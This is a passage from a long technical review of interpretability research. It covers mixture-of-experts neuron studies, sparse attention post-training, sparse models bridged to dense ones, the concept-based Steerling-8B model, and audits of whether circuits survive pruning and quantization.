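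These results apply to neurons only indirectly, because Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean that features don't overlap, which doesn't guarantee that each feature has its own neuron. In networks with ten experts and an ordinary random start, 461 of 1,000 experts represented no feature free of superposition. The researchers show that an MoE network could avoid superposition completely by having an expert for every possible combination of active features, but with 100 features and five active at once, that would take about 75 million experts.

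### MoE-X, a model built for readable neurons

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained MoE language models, called MoE-X, designed to have monosemantic neurons. MoE-X differs from an ordinary MoE model in two ways. Its experts use ReLU, so most of their neurons output exactly zero. Its router estimates from the weights how many neurons each expert would activate on a token and chooses the experts with the fewest.

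They first trained small eight-layer models on written records of chess games. The moves in a chess game determine the board, so researchers know what the model should represent. Coverage measures how well single neurons match properties of the board, using the F1 score of the neuron that best predicts each property. An F1 score of 1 means the neuron catches every true case without false alarms. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board.

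| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GPT-2 style | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Switch (ordinary MoE) | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| PEER (very many tiny experts) | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |

The researchers matched the number of active weights across the models, and the losses are nearly equal. Ordinary routing improved both scores. MoE-X brought a further gain, mainly in reconstruction, and nearly all of it came from ReLU. Adding ReLU to the ordinary MoE model raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829, while adding only the new router raised it to 0.740. But ReLU made the dense model slightly worse on both scores.

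Some of Switch's and MoE-X's advantage in coverage may come from their size. They have 16,384 neurons per layer, four times as many as the dense model, and coverage keeps only the best neuron for each property. In the team's preliminary tests, a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than MoE-X, though the settings may have differed. MoE-X also started from the weights of a trained dense model, which may have given it extra training. But PEER's low scores show that dividing a model into more experts doesn't automatically make its neurons more readable.

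The language models were larger. The small MoE-X had eight experts, two of them active, and 180 million active weights, 45% more than the 124 million in GPT-2 small. On one collection of web text, MoE-X had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for GPT-2 small and 18.4 for the ordinary MoE model. A rough interpolation between GPT-2 small and the medium version, which has 354 million weights and scored 17.2, suggests that a dense model with 180 million weights would score about 20.6. MoE-X would lead that model by about 1 point, instead of the 3 by which it leads GPT-2 small.

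To test interpretability, Yang and colleagues had a language model describe 1,000 random neurons, then checked whether the descriptions predicted which new texts would activate them. The small MoE-X did about as well as GPT-2 small with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an added network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. The medium MoE-X did better, but it is a much bigger model. One clear advantage of MoE-X is that its readable units are the neurons it computes with. The SAE only approximates GPT-2 small's activations, and running the model on that approximation raised perplexity from 22.8 to 31.6.

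### Neurons inside released models

Yang and colleagues designed their model to be readable. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same effect in models trained for capability alone. They compared six MoE models, including Mixtral-8x7B, OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with six dense models of up to 12 billion weights.

Their method, k-sparse probing, trains a simple classifier to recognise a concept from only $k$ neurons. They used 58 concepts, such as verbs, code comments and numerators in LaTeX formulas. If one neuron is enough to recognise verbs, the model has something close to a verb neuron, but if the classifier needs 64, the model spreads the concept over many neurons.

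Experts did better than dense layers at every $k$ the researchers highlight, and the gap was largest for single neurons. OLMoE, which has 7 billion weights and uses 1 billion per token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many per token. The advantage also appeared to grow as routing became sparser. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, had noticeably less clean neurons than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth.

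But the method favours models with many experts. The researchers trained a separate probe for every layer of a dense model and for every expert of an MoE model, then kept the best result for each concept. They trained 32 probes per concept for OLMo-7B, 256 for Mixtral, 1,024 for OLMoE and 6,144 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The best of 6,144 results will usually beat the best of 32 even if the neurons are equally clean, and models with sparser routing mostly had more probes.

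The router also makes probing easier, because the researchers tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. They balanced the examples before this filtering, so the tokens reaching an expert could still be unbalanced. If 90% of them were verbs, a probe that always answered "verb" would have an F1 of 0.95, even if no neuron in the expert distinguished verbs from anything else. Herbst and colleagues point out that the router acts as a first filter and say they wanted to measure what happens after it. That is sensible, but a neuron that is clean only after filtering can't be interpreted without also understanding the router.

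A better control would be to split each dense layer into as many random groups of neurons as the MoE model has experts, and probe every group. Until someone does this, the results are moderate evidence that experts have cleaner neurons, and weaker evidence about how much cleaner they are.

### Do experts have understandable jobs?

Herbst and colleagues also proposed a shortcut in which they explain whole experts rather than the neurons inside them. For each expert, they collected the passages where its output was largest and asked a language model for a one-sentence description. Another language model then used the description to separate ten passages that activated the expert from ten that didn't. For most experts, the F1 score was above 0.8. The descriptions were usually narrower than a subject like biology. For example, one expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, and one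 in an early layer completes chemical suffixes such as "-amine".

One test used new sentences written to fit the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word. OLMoE activates eight experts per token, so this shows little more than that the router selected the expert and its contribution was positive. In 80% of cases the router did not select the expert for sentences written for other experts, but choosing eight of the 64 experts at random would leave a given one out 87.5% of the time. The informative result is that the router consistently chose the expert for sentences that matched its description.

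To measure experts' contributions in more detail, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *SAE Interprets MoE*) trained an SAE with about a million features on the output of each of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because that output is a weighted sum over experts, they could calculate exactly how much each expert adds to a feature before the SAE applies its cutoff. They called an expert dominant for a feature if it supplied at least 20% of the positive contributions, averaged over 1.5 billion tokens. An even split among all 128 experts would give each one 0.8%.

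Between 57% and 62% of the features in each layer had exactly one dominant expert, and at least 85% had one or two. An expert needs to supply only 20% of a feature to count as dominant. Contributions were still concentrated, and in layer 30 the largest contributor to an active feature supplied 51% of it on average, while the largest router weight averaged only 23%.

Some experts had a clear theme. About 87% of the features sampled from expert 50 in layer 30 were about Java programming, compared with 2% of those sampled from other experts. Another expert specialised in front-end web code and another in geometry. But expert 72 combined algorithms with physical exercise. The study covers only one model, and SAE features are imperfect approximations.

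Expert 72 fits the argument in *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) that an expert usually handles a collection of unrelated things. A feature about spices and a feature about C code rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference, just as rare features share a dimension in superposition. Load balancing may also contribute, because the router has to spread a small training batch over all the experts even when the batch contains mostly medical text.

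For each expert, they took the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would choose it and assigned each feature to one of about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had one topic, its 20 features would all fall into one group, while random features would fall into about 16.6. The averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, and 10.8 for OLMoE, so experts are more coherent than chance but far from having a single topic. With so many groups, though, related features such as Java imports and web page layout could land in different ones, so eleven groups need not mean eleven unrelated topics.

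Lasy and colleagues also tested descriptions written by the method of Herbst and colleagues and got F1 scores of 0.38 and 0.31, far below the original study's 0.8. Much of the difference comes from the tests. Half the passages in the original study were positive, so always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15% positives, where it would give 0.26, and they included passages where the expert had a weaker effect. Descriptions based on many SAE features scored 0.49 and 0.60 on this harder test. A short label therefore seems to capture what an expert does when it is most active but miss much of what it does the rest of the time.

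Older evidence on experts is also mixed. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) describes several studies that found experts specialising in tokens such as special characters or auxiliary verbs, but no pattern by topic. It suggests that the 8 to 32 experts in those models may have been too few to show one. The number of experts could also explain why Zhuo and colleagues, who studied 128, found clearer themes than Lasy and colleagues, who studied models with 32 and 64. The two teams also measured different things, one examining what experts write and the other when the router selects them.

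Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give a reason to doubt that adding experts will make models easier to interpret. A router is a single matrix, so tokens with similar residual streams get similar scores. Explaining why a token went to an expert therefore requires knowing what the residual stream represents at that point, which is the same hard problem as in dense models. In the five models they studied, deeper layers sometimes used nearly identical experts for unrelated texts, and the experts used on a prompt didn't predict those used while the model wrote its answer. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) similarly reports that the directions used by different experts overlap heavily in 18 layers of six models.

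### From a named expert to a circuit

Even if every expert had one clear job, tracing a circuit would still take more work. The LaTeX expert's label, for example, describes what the expert outputs, but not how the model stores which bracket is open or how that information reaches the last token. Gao and colleagues explained both steps for quotation marks by tracing the string-closing circuit. That circuit also depends on an attention head, and MoE models normally leave attention dense. The indirect object identification circuit consists entirely of attention heads, so routing in the MLP layers does not directly simplify it.

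For a single token, Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 6,144 of the 98,304 MLP neurons in each layer. A dense model with the same MLP compute per token would have only 6,144 neurons per layer, so the mixture-of-experts model has just as many to examine on one token and many more over a whole text. Each neuron takes input from all 2,048 channels in either model. At equal compute, any improvement in the interpretability of the MLP layers therefore has to come from neurons that are individually easier to interpret.

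In layer 30, each expert is also dominant for about 9,200 SAE features on average, or 12 per neuron. This suggests that a label like "Java" covers thousands of smaller distinctions that a circuit would have to separate. The number doesn't measure superposition, though, because Zhuo and colleagues chose the size of the dictionary and SAEs can split one feature into several.

Routing also adds decisions that a dense model doesn't have. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose eight experts out of 128, and the model makes this choice again in each layer. Some of the choices may not have a satisfying explanation. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers' choices in four models with other sets of experts that used the same amount of compute. The routers chose well on tokens the models predicted confidently. But on the uncertain tokens that matter most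 in hard reasoning, the routers' choices didn't indicate which experts would help, and better sets were available.

The choice of experts complicates ablation. Suppose a model uses the eight experts with the highest scores, and the eighth scores 2.10 and the ninth 2.05. Ablating something in an earlier layer might lower the eighth expert's score by 0.06, and the model would then use the ninth expert instead. The measured effect would combine the loss of the ablated part with the change of expert. A researcher could hold the choice of experts fixed, but would then miss any circuit that works by changing which experts are chosen. Researchers who make claims about a circuit in an MoE model should therefore state whether they held the choice of experts fixed.

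Some research comes closer to tracing behaviours through experts. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) cites a study of "knowledge circuits" in Qwen 1.5-MoE, where experts specialised in associations such as countries and their capitals. Recalling a stored fact is a definite behaviour, but it may need much less computation than tracking nested brackets. Lasy and colleagues mention other studies in which switching off a few experts turned a model's refusals of unsafe requests on or off, or half the experts were enough for most of a model's coding ability. Such results help locate a behaviour, which can be useful even without identifying a circuit, but they don't show that the experts do only that job or how they do it.

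Making experts smaller and more numerous might eventually give each one a single function. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which routing became more interpretable with very large numbers of experts, but note that this takes more experts than is optimal for compute. If so, MoE models also face a trade-off between compute efficiency and interpretability, though perhaps a milder one.

A direct test would add an MoE model to the proposed comparison of dense and activation-sparse models on Gao and colleagues' 20 tasks. The edge count should include the router's connections, and the tests should allow the routing to change. If the MoE circuits were still smaller, routing would help with both compute efficiency and interpretability at that size.

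## Retraining or designing larger models to be readable

Weight sparsity makes circuits smaller but increases the compute needed to run a model. Activation sparsity and expert routing save compute, but nobody has shown that they make circuits smaller. Some researchers therefore start from an ordinary dense model, or something close to one, and try to make it readable without losing its efficiency. They have retrained a model with 7 billion weights so that its attention heads make very few connections, tied small sparse models to dense ones, and built a model with 8 billion weights that divides each prediction among named concepts.

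An earlier attempt at such a design moved superposition instead of removing it. Barez and colleagues describe softmax linear units, a 2022 activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete, so that the strongest suppress the rest. More neurons came to respond to a single concept, but the suppressed neurons still carried many features each, at low strength, and a later normalization step could amplify them again. Any method that constrains only one part of a model could likewise move superposition to the parts it leaves unconstrained.

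### Closing most attention connections

An ordinary attention head never gives an earlier token a weight of exactly zero, so every token has at least a weak connection to every token before it. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave each connection a gate that can shut it off completely. They added the gates to two existing models, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and OLMo with 7 billion, and then trained both models further.

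The score $s$ of the match between two tokens determines both the attention weight and the probability $\sigma(s)$ that the gate is open. The function $\sigma$ is S-shaped and gives 98% for a score of 4 and 2% for a score of −4. During training, the model opens or shuts each gate at random according to its probability and multiplies the attention weight by 1 if the gate is open and by 0 if it is shut. The sum of the probabilities is the expected number of open connections, so four connections with scores of 4, 4, −4 and −4 count as two.

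Training tries to make this number as small as possible while keeping the loss at or below a target $\tau$. It does so with the objective

$$\text{expected open connections} + \lambda\,(\text{loss} - \tau),$$

in which $\lambda$ changes as training goes on. When the loss is above the target, $\lambda$ grows, and training concentrates on better predictions. When the loss is below the target, $\lambda$ shrinks, and training goes back to closing connections. Nobody has to guess in advance how many connections the model can do without. The researchers also penalised differences between the retrained model's predictions and the original's, which made training more stable.

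The original GPT-2 had a loss of 3.48, and the researchers set a target of 3.50. For OLMo, they allowed a rise from 2.25 to 2.29. Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, with 0.22% of connections open in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo. GPT-2 worked on texts of 64 tokens, which give each head 2,080 possible connections, so about five were open per head.

A head in the retrained model can therefore copy nothing for most tokens. An ordinary head must attend to something, and often attends to the first token when there is nothing useful to copy. From the sixth layer on, heads in the retrained GPT-2 barely attended to the first token, so some of the connections that disappeared were probably doing nothing useful before retraining.

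Draye and colleagues say in their abstract that the models keep their original loss, but their targets allow it to rise by 0.6% in GPT-2 and 1.8% in OLMo. Small rises like these can be equivalent to losing a good deal of training compute, as they were in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied. Draye and colleagues also report that OLMo largely kept its benchmark performance, but they show the scores only in a chart.

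In a smaller experiment, they trained a dense and a sparse version of the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 on the same 5 billion extra tokens. On two tests of finding a fact in a long text, the dense model scored 91.8% and 92.5%, and the sparse model 91.9% and 92.2%. This comparison is fairer because both versions had the same extra training, though the researchers call it preliminary.

The retrained models are easier to read but take no less compute to run. The GPU still has to compute a score for every pair of tokens to determine which gates are open, and the gates add a little computation. The researchers' program used the GPU slightly less efficiently than FlashAttention, the standard fast program for attention. The MLP layers need as much compute as before. The extra training took a single H100 GPU 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo, which is modest compared with training a weight-sparse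 model from scratch.

### How much smaller the circuits became

In a toy model trained to add two-digit numbers, ordinary attention spread information about each digit over all the tokens. Adding a penalty on connections made each digit of the answer attend to the digits added to produce it, and the next layer attended to the carry only when there was one.

For the language models, Draye and colleagues used pairs of prompts with different answers. They replaced each head's output on one prompt with its output on the other, and ranked the heads by how much this changed the model's preference for the right answer. They then kept the top-ranked heads, froze the rest, and counted how many heads it took to recover 90% of the preference. To continue a repeated string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the retrained one needed nine.

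The other tasks included indirect object identification (IOI), with longer sentences for OLMo, and completing the description of a Python function. Across these tasks, the original models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the retrained models' circuits. When the researchers ranked single connections within heads instead of whole heads, the original circuits had 5.4 to 97 times as many connections.

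The larger range is partly a direct result of the training objective, which closed more than 99% of the connections. The number of heads is better evidence because the objective didn't penalise heads. Neither range is comparable with the sixteenfold reduction in weight-sparse models, where an edge is a single weight.

Ranking components one at a time is less likely to produce false circuits than the pruning search that Drori criticised, because it doesn't try combinations until one works. But for each model, the researchers froze the remaining components at zero or at their mean, whichever gave the smaller circuit. Reaching the 90% threshold shows only that a circuit is sufficient, and the averages come from 20 prompts per task.

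Closing connections also made it faster to explain GPT-2 with transcoders, which imitate a model's MLP layers through sparse features. The researchers traced, in a graph, how features for "large" led the model to complete "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". More than 40 attention heads carried 80% of this influence in the original model, compared with five in the retrained one. The researchers could also see that the five heads attended to "large" because features for both "opposite" and "large" made that token a match. Computing one such graph took several minutes instead of several hours.

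These explanations apply only to the retrained model. The most important heads for IOI and for a task about years overlapped by only 40 to 50% between the original and retrained GPT-2. Draye and colleagues expected this, because they wanted training to reorganise the computation. A developer who wants to rely on the simpler circuits therefore has to deploy the retrained model.

Retraining makes the route that information takes between tokens readable, but this is only a coarse part of a circuit. Each open connection still passes through dense matrices inside the head, and the MLP layers, where the model might look up a fact or compare a bracket count with a threshold, are as dense as before. Even so, the retrained OLMo comes closer than any of the weight-sparse or mixture-of-experts models to being both compute-efficient and interpretable circuit by circuit. It has 7 billion weights, takes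 nearly the same compute to run as the original, and has smaller circuits at a slightly higher loss.

### Tying a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues also tried leaving a dense model unchanged and training a weight-sparse model to explain it. Users would run the dense model with its usual amount of compute, while researchers studied the sparse one.

A bridge before every attention part and every MLP part translates between the two models' residual streams. It goes from dense to sparse by applying a linear map and keeping only the largest values, and it goes back with a second linear map.

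The sparse model learns to predict text as usual, but its training loss has three extra terms. The first measures how far activations translated between the dense and sparse models, in either direction, are from the real ones. For the second, the dense model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates the result, and the sparse model runs the remaining layers. The loss increases if the final prediction differs from the dense model's own prediction. The third does the same in reverse, with the sparse model starting and the dense model finishing.

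The hybrid runs require each model to continue from the other's intermediate results. They are meant to stop the sparse model from reaching the same answers by a completely different method. Ideally, any mixture of the two models would work. A four-layer model has four attention blocks and four MLPs, and each could come from either model, which makes 256 mixtures. Training covers only the mixtures that switch models once.

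Gao and colleagues tested the bridges on the task of closing a string with the right quotation mark. They pruned the sparse model to find its circuit, which resembled the string-closing circuit in their larger model, and picked out a channel that recorded the type of quote. They then gave the models a string that opened with a double quote and worked out how the channel would have differed if the quote had been single. A bridge converted this difference into a change in the dense model's activations at each token $t$:

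$$\Delta_t = s\,\left(a_t^{\text{single}} - a_t^{\text{double}}\right) g$$

Here $a_t$ is the channel's activation, and $g$ is the direction in the dense model that the bridge assigns to the channel, rescaled because the two residual streams differ in size. The steering strength $s$ runs from 0 to 1. For example, if the channel's activation were 2 for a double quote and −2 for a single quote (invented numbers), steering at full strength would move the dense activations by $-4g$. As $s$ increased, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

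A second experiment used a channel that was strongly negative on lines starting with "if", "while" or "except", which all end in a colon. The researchers gave the dense model code ending in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. When they moved the model's activations towards those for "while True", a colon became more likely, but the effect was weaker than for quotes.

These results show that the dense model has a direction for the type of quote and that the sparse model's channel lines up with it, but not that the dense model finds the quote and copies its type the way the sparse circuit does. A researcher could probably find a similar direction without any sparse model, by subtracting the dense model's activations on one prompt from those on the other. A more convincing test would be to use the sparse circuit to predict an unexpected mistake and then find that mistake in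 the dense model it is tied to.

So a bridged sparse model contains circuits that can be traced down to single weights, but it is unclear how well they describe the dense model. Both experiments used models with only four layers. Explaining a leading model in full would require a sparse model of similar ability, which Gao and colleagues consider infeasible. They instead propose training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important kind of text, such as text involving deception, refusals or pursuing goals. The result might support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

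This would take less compute, but nobody knows how much less, because even a narrow range of text might require a large computation. Closing a string depends on one earlier token, whereas deceiving someone could draw on much of what a model knows about people and the world.

### A language model with named concepts

Concept bottleneck models are classifiers that first score a list of concepts people understand and then base their prediction only on those scores. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to text in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their model, Steerling-8B, comes from the company Guide Labs and has 8 billion weights.

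Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It learns to fill in blanked-out tokens instead of always predicting the next token. It writes text in blocks from left to right and can fill in several tokens of a block at once.

The developers first built a list of about 33,000 concepts by collecting hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from millions of documents and merging them. The concepts range from broad topics such as sports to narrow ones such as ranked-choice voting, and also cover style, such as sarcasm. The developers then trained another model to label each passage in more than a trillion tokens of text with these concepts.

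Inside Steerling-8B, the concept module sits between the transformer layers and the final matrix that scores each possible token. It represents the transformer's output as a sum of concept directions and a remainder. Because the final matrix is linear, the score $\ell_y$ of a token $y$ is also a sum:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Each $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of one concept, and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept accounts for. If "penicillin" had a score of 6.0, for example, 3.1 might come from "antibiotics", 1.4 from "history of medicine" and 1.5 from everything else. These terms add up exactly to the score, which is an advantage over methods that approximate a finished model.

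An exact sum can still mislead if the labels are wrong. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. The concept's reported contribution would be correct, but a reader would misunderstand what had influenced the prediction.

Training with blanks also reduces the risk that ablation will push a model into states that never arose in training. A user can measure how much a word in the prompt matters by replacing it with a blank, since blanks appear throughout training. Steerling-8B can also retrieve training texts whose representations are similar to that of its output, although this similarity doesn't show that those texts caused the output.

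### What the concepts cost

The developers trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion with more code and mathematics. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training took about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, though the estimate is rough for a diffusion model. The concept module makes up 4% of the weights, and the developers expect that share to be less than 1% in much larger models.

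Madsen and colleagues report that the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The developers made this comparison themselves, and it doesn't show how much the concept module reduces performance, because the other models also differ in their training data and methods. Good data could have made up for a loss caused by the module.

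Their scaling study provides a better comparison. They trained both diffusion models and ordinary next-token models, with and without concepts, over a thousandfold range of compute. They conclude that the concepts add a small, fixed overhead, which they describe as a shift in the exponents that relate compute to the best choice of model. But the effect of a fixed shift in an exponent can grow with compute. If a quantity grows as a power of compute, lowering the exponent by 0.01 reduces the quantity by about 7% over a thousandfold increase in compute, and by more after that.

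The study also predicted Steerling-8B's own loss to within 0.11. That is not very precise for this purpose, because an error of that size could easily hide considerable extra compute. Comparing Steerling-8B with a model of the same size trained on the same text without concepts would give a clearer answer.

### Outside tests

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) independently tested how far the released Steerling-8B's predictions depend on its labelled concepts, but did not check its benchmark scores. They calculated how small changes in the model's internal state would affect the prediction, and whether the same changes would affect the concepts. A score of 0 means the concepts account for all of the prediction's sensitivity to these changes, and a score of 1 means they account for none.

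The score fell below 0.1 when the researchers included the 500 or so most active concepts, about 1.5% of the 33,000. The written reasoning of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, scored above 0.8 on the same measure. The labelled concepts in Steerling-8B therefore do contribute to its predictions. But 500 concepts are too many for a person to check for each token, and when the researchers kept only the 16 most active ones, the model's predictions got worse.

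This test doesn't show how much of a prediction passes through unlabelled parts. Besides its 33,000 labelled concepts, Steerling-8B has about 101,000 that it learned without labels, which Barbiero and colleagues left out of their calculation. Madsen and colleagues report that a smaller share of the prediction bypasses the concepts as training compute increases, but a reader also learns little from concepts that have no human label.

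Small models give a better idea of how much the unlabelled parts matter. Barbiero and colleagues trained five models with GPT-2's design on the same simple stories. One was an ordinary model, and the other four used 623 concepts. One of those four had to predict each token from the concepts alone, and its perplexity was more than ten times the ordinary model's, so its loss was at least 2.3 higher. The other three, including one modelled on Steerling-8B, also had an unlabelled remainder, which closed most of the gap.

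In these models, most of the difference between a poor language model and a good one came from the unlabeled part. A list of 33,000 concepts would presumably do better than one of 623, but many things that determine the next token, such as grammar or a character's exact name, are hard to put on any such list.

The remainder can also weaken the concepts' effect on predictions. When the researchers changed a concept in a model whose remainder was unrestricted, the effect on the next token was only about a third as large as in the model that used concepts alone. The effect was about twice as large in a model of their own design, where the concept part is trained to predict as well as it can by itself and the remainder is trained only to correct its errors.

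Changing concepts had a smaller average effect in the Steerling-like model than in any of the others, but turning off a group of related concepts cut the probability of the matching words more sharply, to close to zero. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers had to change this model's concepts in the early layers rather than just before the output.

The researchers' best design only came within a small factor of the ordinary model's perplexity, which is weaker than the abstract's claim that models built according to their theory match ordinary ones. Even a perplexity 1.2 times as high would mean a loss 0.18 higher, more than the total rise that Draye and colleagues allowed in OLMo.

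### Concepts are not circuits

A list of concepts explains the last step of a prediction but not how the transformer layers worked out which concepts were present. Those layers are as dense as the ones in other models. Madsen and colleagues agree that their guarantee covers particular questions about the output and not every neuron or attention head.

The nested list example from the weight-sparse models shows the difference. Steerling-8B might attribute a closing bracket to a concept such as "Python code". That attribution would be true, but it wouldn't show whether the model counts brackets or averages over them, so nobody could use it to predict that long lists cause mistakes. Labels that apply to whole passages are also unlikely to record how many brackets are open at a given token.

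The concepts could still make circuits easier to find, because a researcher could start from a named concept such as "antibiotics" and trace back to the heads and neurons that activate it, instead of starting from the score of a single word. Training with concepts might even make the earlier layers simpler. Researchers could test this with the models from the scaling study by comparing the circuits found in a model that has the concept module with those found in one of equal loss that doesn't.

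## Checking whether circuits survive compression

A circuit explanation applies to the model in which researchers traced the circuit. Developers often deploy a pruned, quantized or distilled copy instead, and usually accept it if its accuracy and perplexity stay close to the original's. These metrics don't show whether the copy still produces a behaviour in the same way, so a developer has to run the same interventions on both models to find out.

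### The steps of an audit

1. Choose a set of prompts for the behaviour, including kinds that nobody used to find the circuit. Record the original model's accuracy and the gap between its scores for the right and wrong answers.
2. For each part of the circuit, record how much it adds to that gap, what its heads attend to, and how far the gap falls after ablation.
3. Take the same measurements on a second sample of prompts and on random parts outside the circuit, to see how much the numbers vary without any compression.
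4. Compress the model and repeat everything with the same prompts and the same kind of ablation.
5. Where the two models differ, copy activations from the original into the compressed model and see whether the right answer returns.
6. Search for the circuit again in the compressed model, because other parts may have taken over.

The contributions in step 2 are easy to calculate because each head adds its own output to the residual stream. If a head raises the score for "Mary" by 2.0 and the score for "John" by 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to the gap. The sign matters as much as the size, because a head that contributes −1.5 after compression shifts the scores toward the wrong answer.

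These contributions also reveal damage that other parts of the model compensate for. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of ten attention heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits. These heads retrieve the right name in the IOI task. Their direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the gap at the output fell by only 0.54 because changes elsewhere in the network made up the difference. A test of the output alone would therefore have missed about two-thirds of the damage. In the same team's ablation experiments, for example, heads that normally suppress the predicted name did so less after the damage. The rounding was deliberately poor, so a good quantizer would do less harm. However, larger models compensated for a smaller share of comparable damage.

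### Removed circuits and reversed circuits

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 small in twelve ways and examined the 26 heads of its IOI circuit each time. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the MLP neurons, chosen either at random or by the size of their weights, and did not retrain the model afterwards. The table shows four of the results. The last column covers the name movers, the heads that normally attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

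| Version of GPT-2 small | Perplexity | IOI accuracy | Average score gap | Name movers' contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5 | 94.8% | 2.94 | 100% |
| Without 50% of heads, by size | 41.2 | 45.7% | −0.20 | 0% |
| Without 30% of heads, at random | 140.1 | 36.4% | −0.71 | −9% |
| Without 30% of neurons, by size | 74.6 | 17.7% | −2.48 | −31% |

Many of the circuit's late heads have small weights, so pruning half the heads by weight size removed the name mover heads. The model then chose between the two names almost at random. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call this "circuit zeroing".

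Pruning 30% of the neurons by size left all 26 heads in place, but the name movers now copied the wrong name. One of them gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and only 5% to the right one. Before pruning, the name movers together added 3.58 to the gap, and afterward they subtracted 1.10 from it, a reversal called circuit inversion. Checking only that the circuit's heads still existed would have missed this.

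The inverted model had lower perplexity than the one that had lost 30% of its heads at random, even though its score gap was far worse. Its perplexity was still a warning, at more than six times the original value, and nobody would deploy such a model. An accuracy test on the task would also have caught the problem, because the model scored 17.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The internal check showed why the model failed, which matters for repairing it. The experiment shows that inversion can happen, but not that it happens at the milder levels of pruning that developers use.

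The cause of the inversion is uncertain. Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that pruning removed the largest neurons, which carried information the name movers needed. But they describe removing the neurons with the smallest incoming weights. They also ranked neurons across the whole model when pruning by size, but removed an equal share from each layer when pruning at random, so the worse result could come from concentrating the damage in a few layers.

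When the audit was repeated on the year-completion task, known as Greater-Than, pruning 30% of the neurons by size cut accuracy from 94.0% to 0.2%, while pruning 30% of the heads by size cut it to 66.1%. MLP layers perform most of the computation in this circuit, so pruning their neurons removes that computation directly. A developer therefore can't use an audit of one circuit to show that another survives compression.

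### Blurred features in quantized models

A developer may understand a model through its learned features rather than through a circuit of attention heads. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that others had trained on two unquantized models to quantized versions of those models, without changing the SAEs. The quantizer uses the largest weight feeding each output to set a shared scale for all the weights feeding that output. For example, at 4 bits, a largest weight of 0.7 gives steps of 0.1, so a weight of 0.04 rounds to zero.

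Duan compared each feature's activations in the two versions of a model on the same tokens. Duan classed a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was lower.

| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: change in perplexity | Pythia-70M: features surviving | Gemma-2-2B: change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: features surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
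| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, Gemma-2-2B's perplexity improved while 18.7% of its active features degraded. None fell below a correlation of 0.5, so no features had disappeared.

The improvement in perplexity is less reliable than the loss of features. Before quantization, the model's perplexity was 459, or 46 when Duan gave it more context, and both figures are very high for a model of this size. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, measured a similar perplexity of 410 for the same model and suspected a mismatch in context length. If the model was not running properly, rounding its weights might have helped for reasons that don't apply in normal use. The loss of features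 is better established because it grew steadily as the number of bits fell in both models. Comparing unquantized Pythia-70M with itself also gave a perfect correlation, so the method doesn't show damage where there is none.

Lowering the correlation cutoff from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the share of features that survive in Pythia-70M at 6 bits from 62% to 80%. Correlation is also unaffected by a uniform change in strength, so a feature that became half as strong on every token would still count as surviving. The 4-bit figures come from the simplest form of rounding, whereas developers use methods at 4 bits that take more care to reduce the error.

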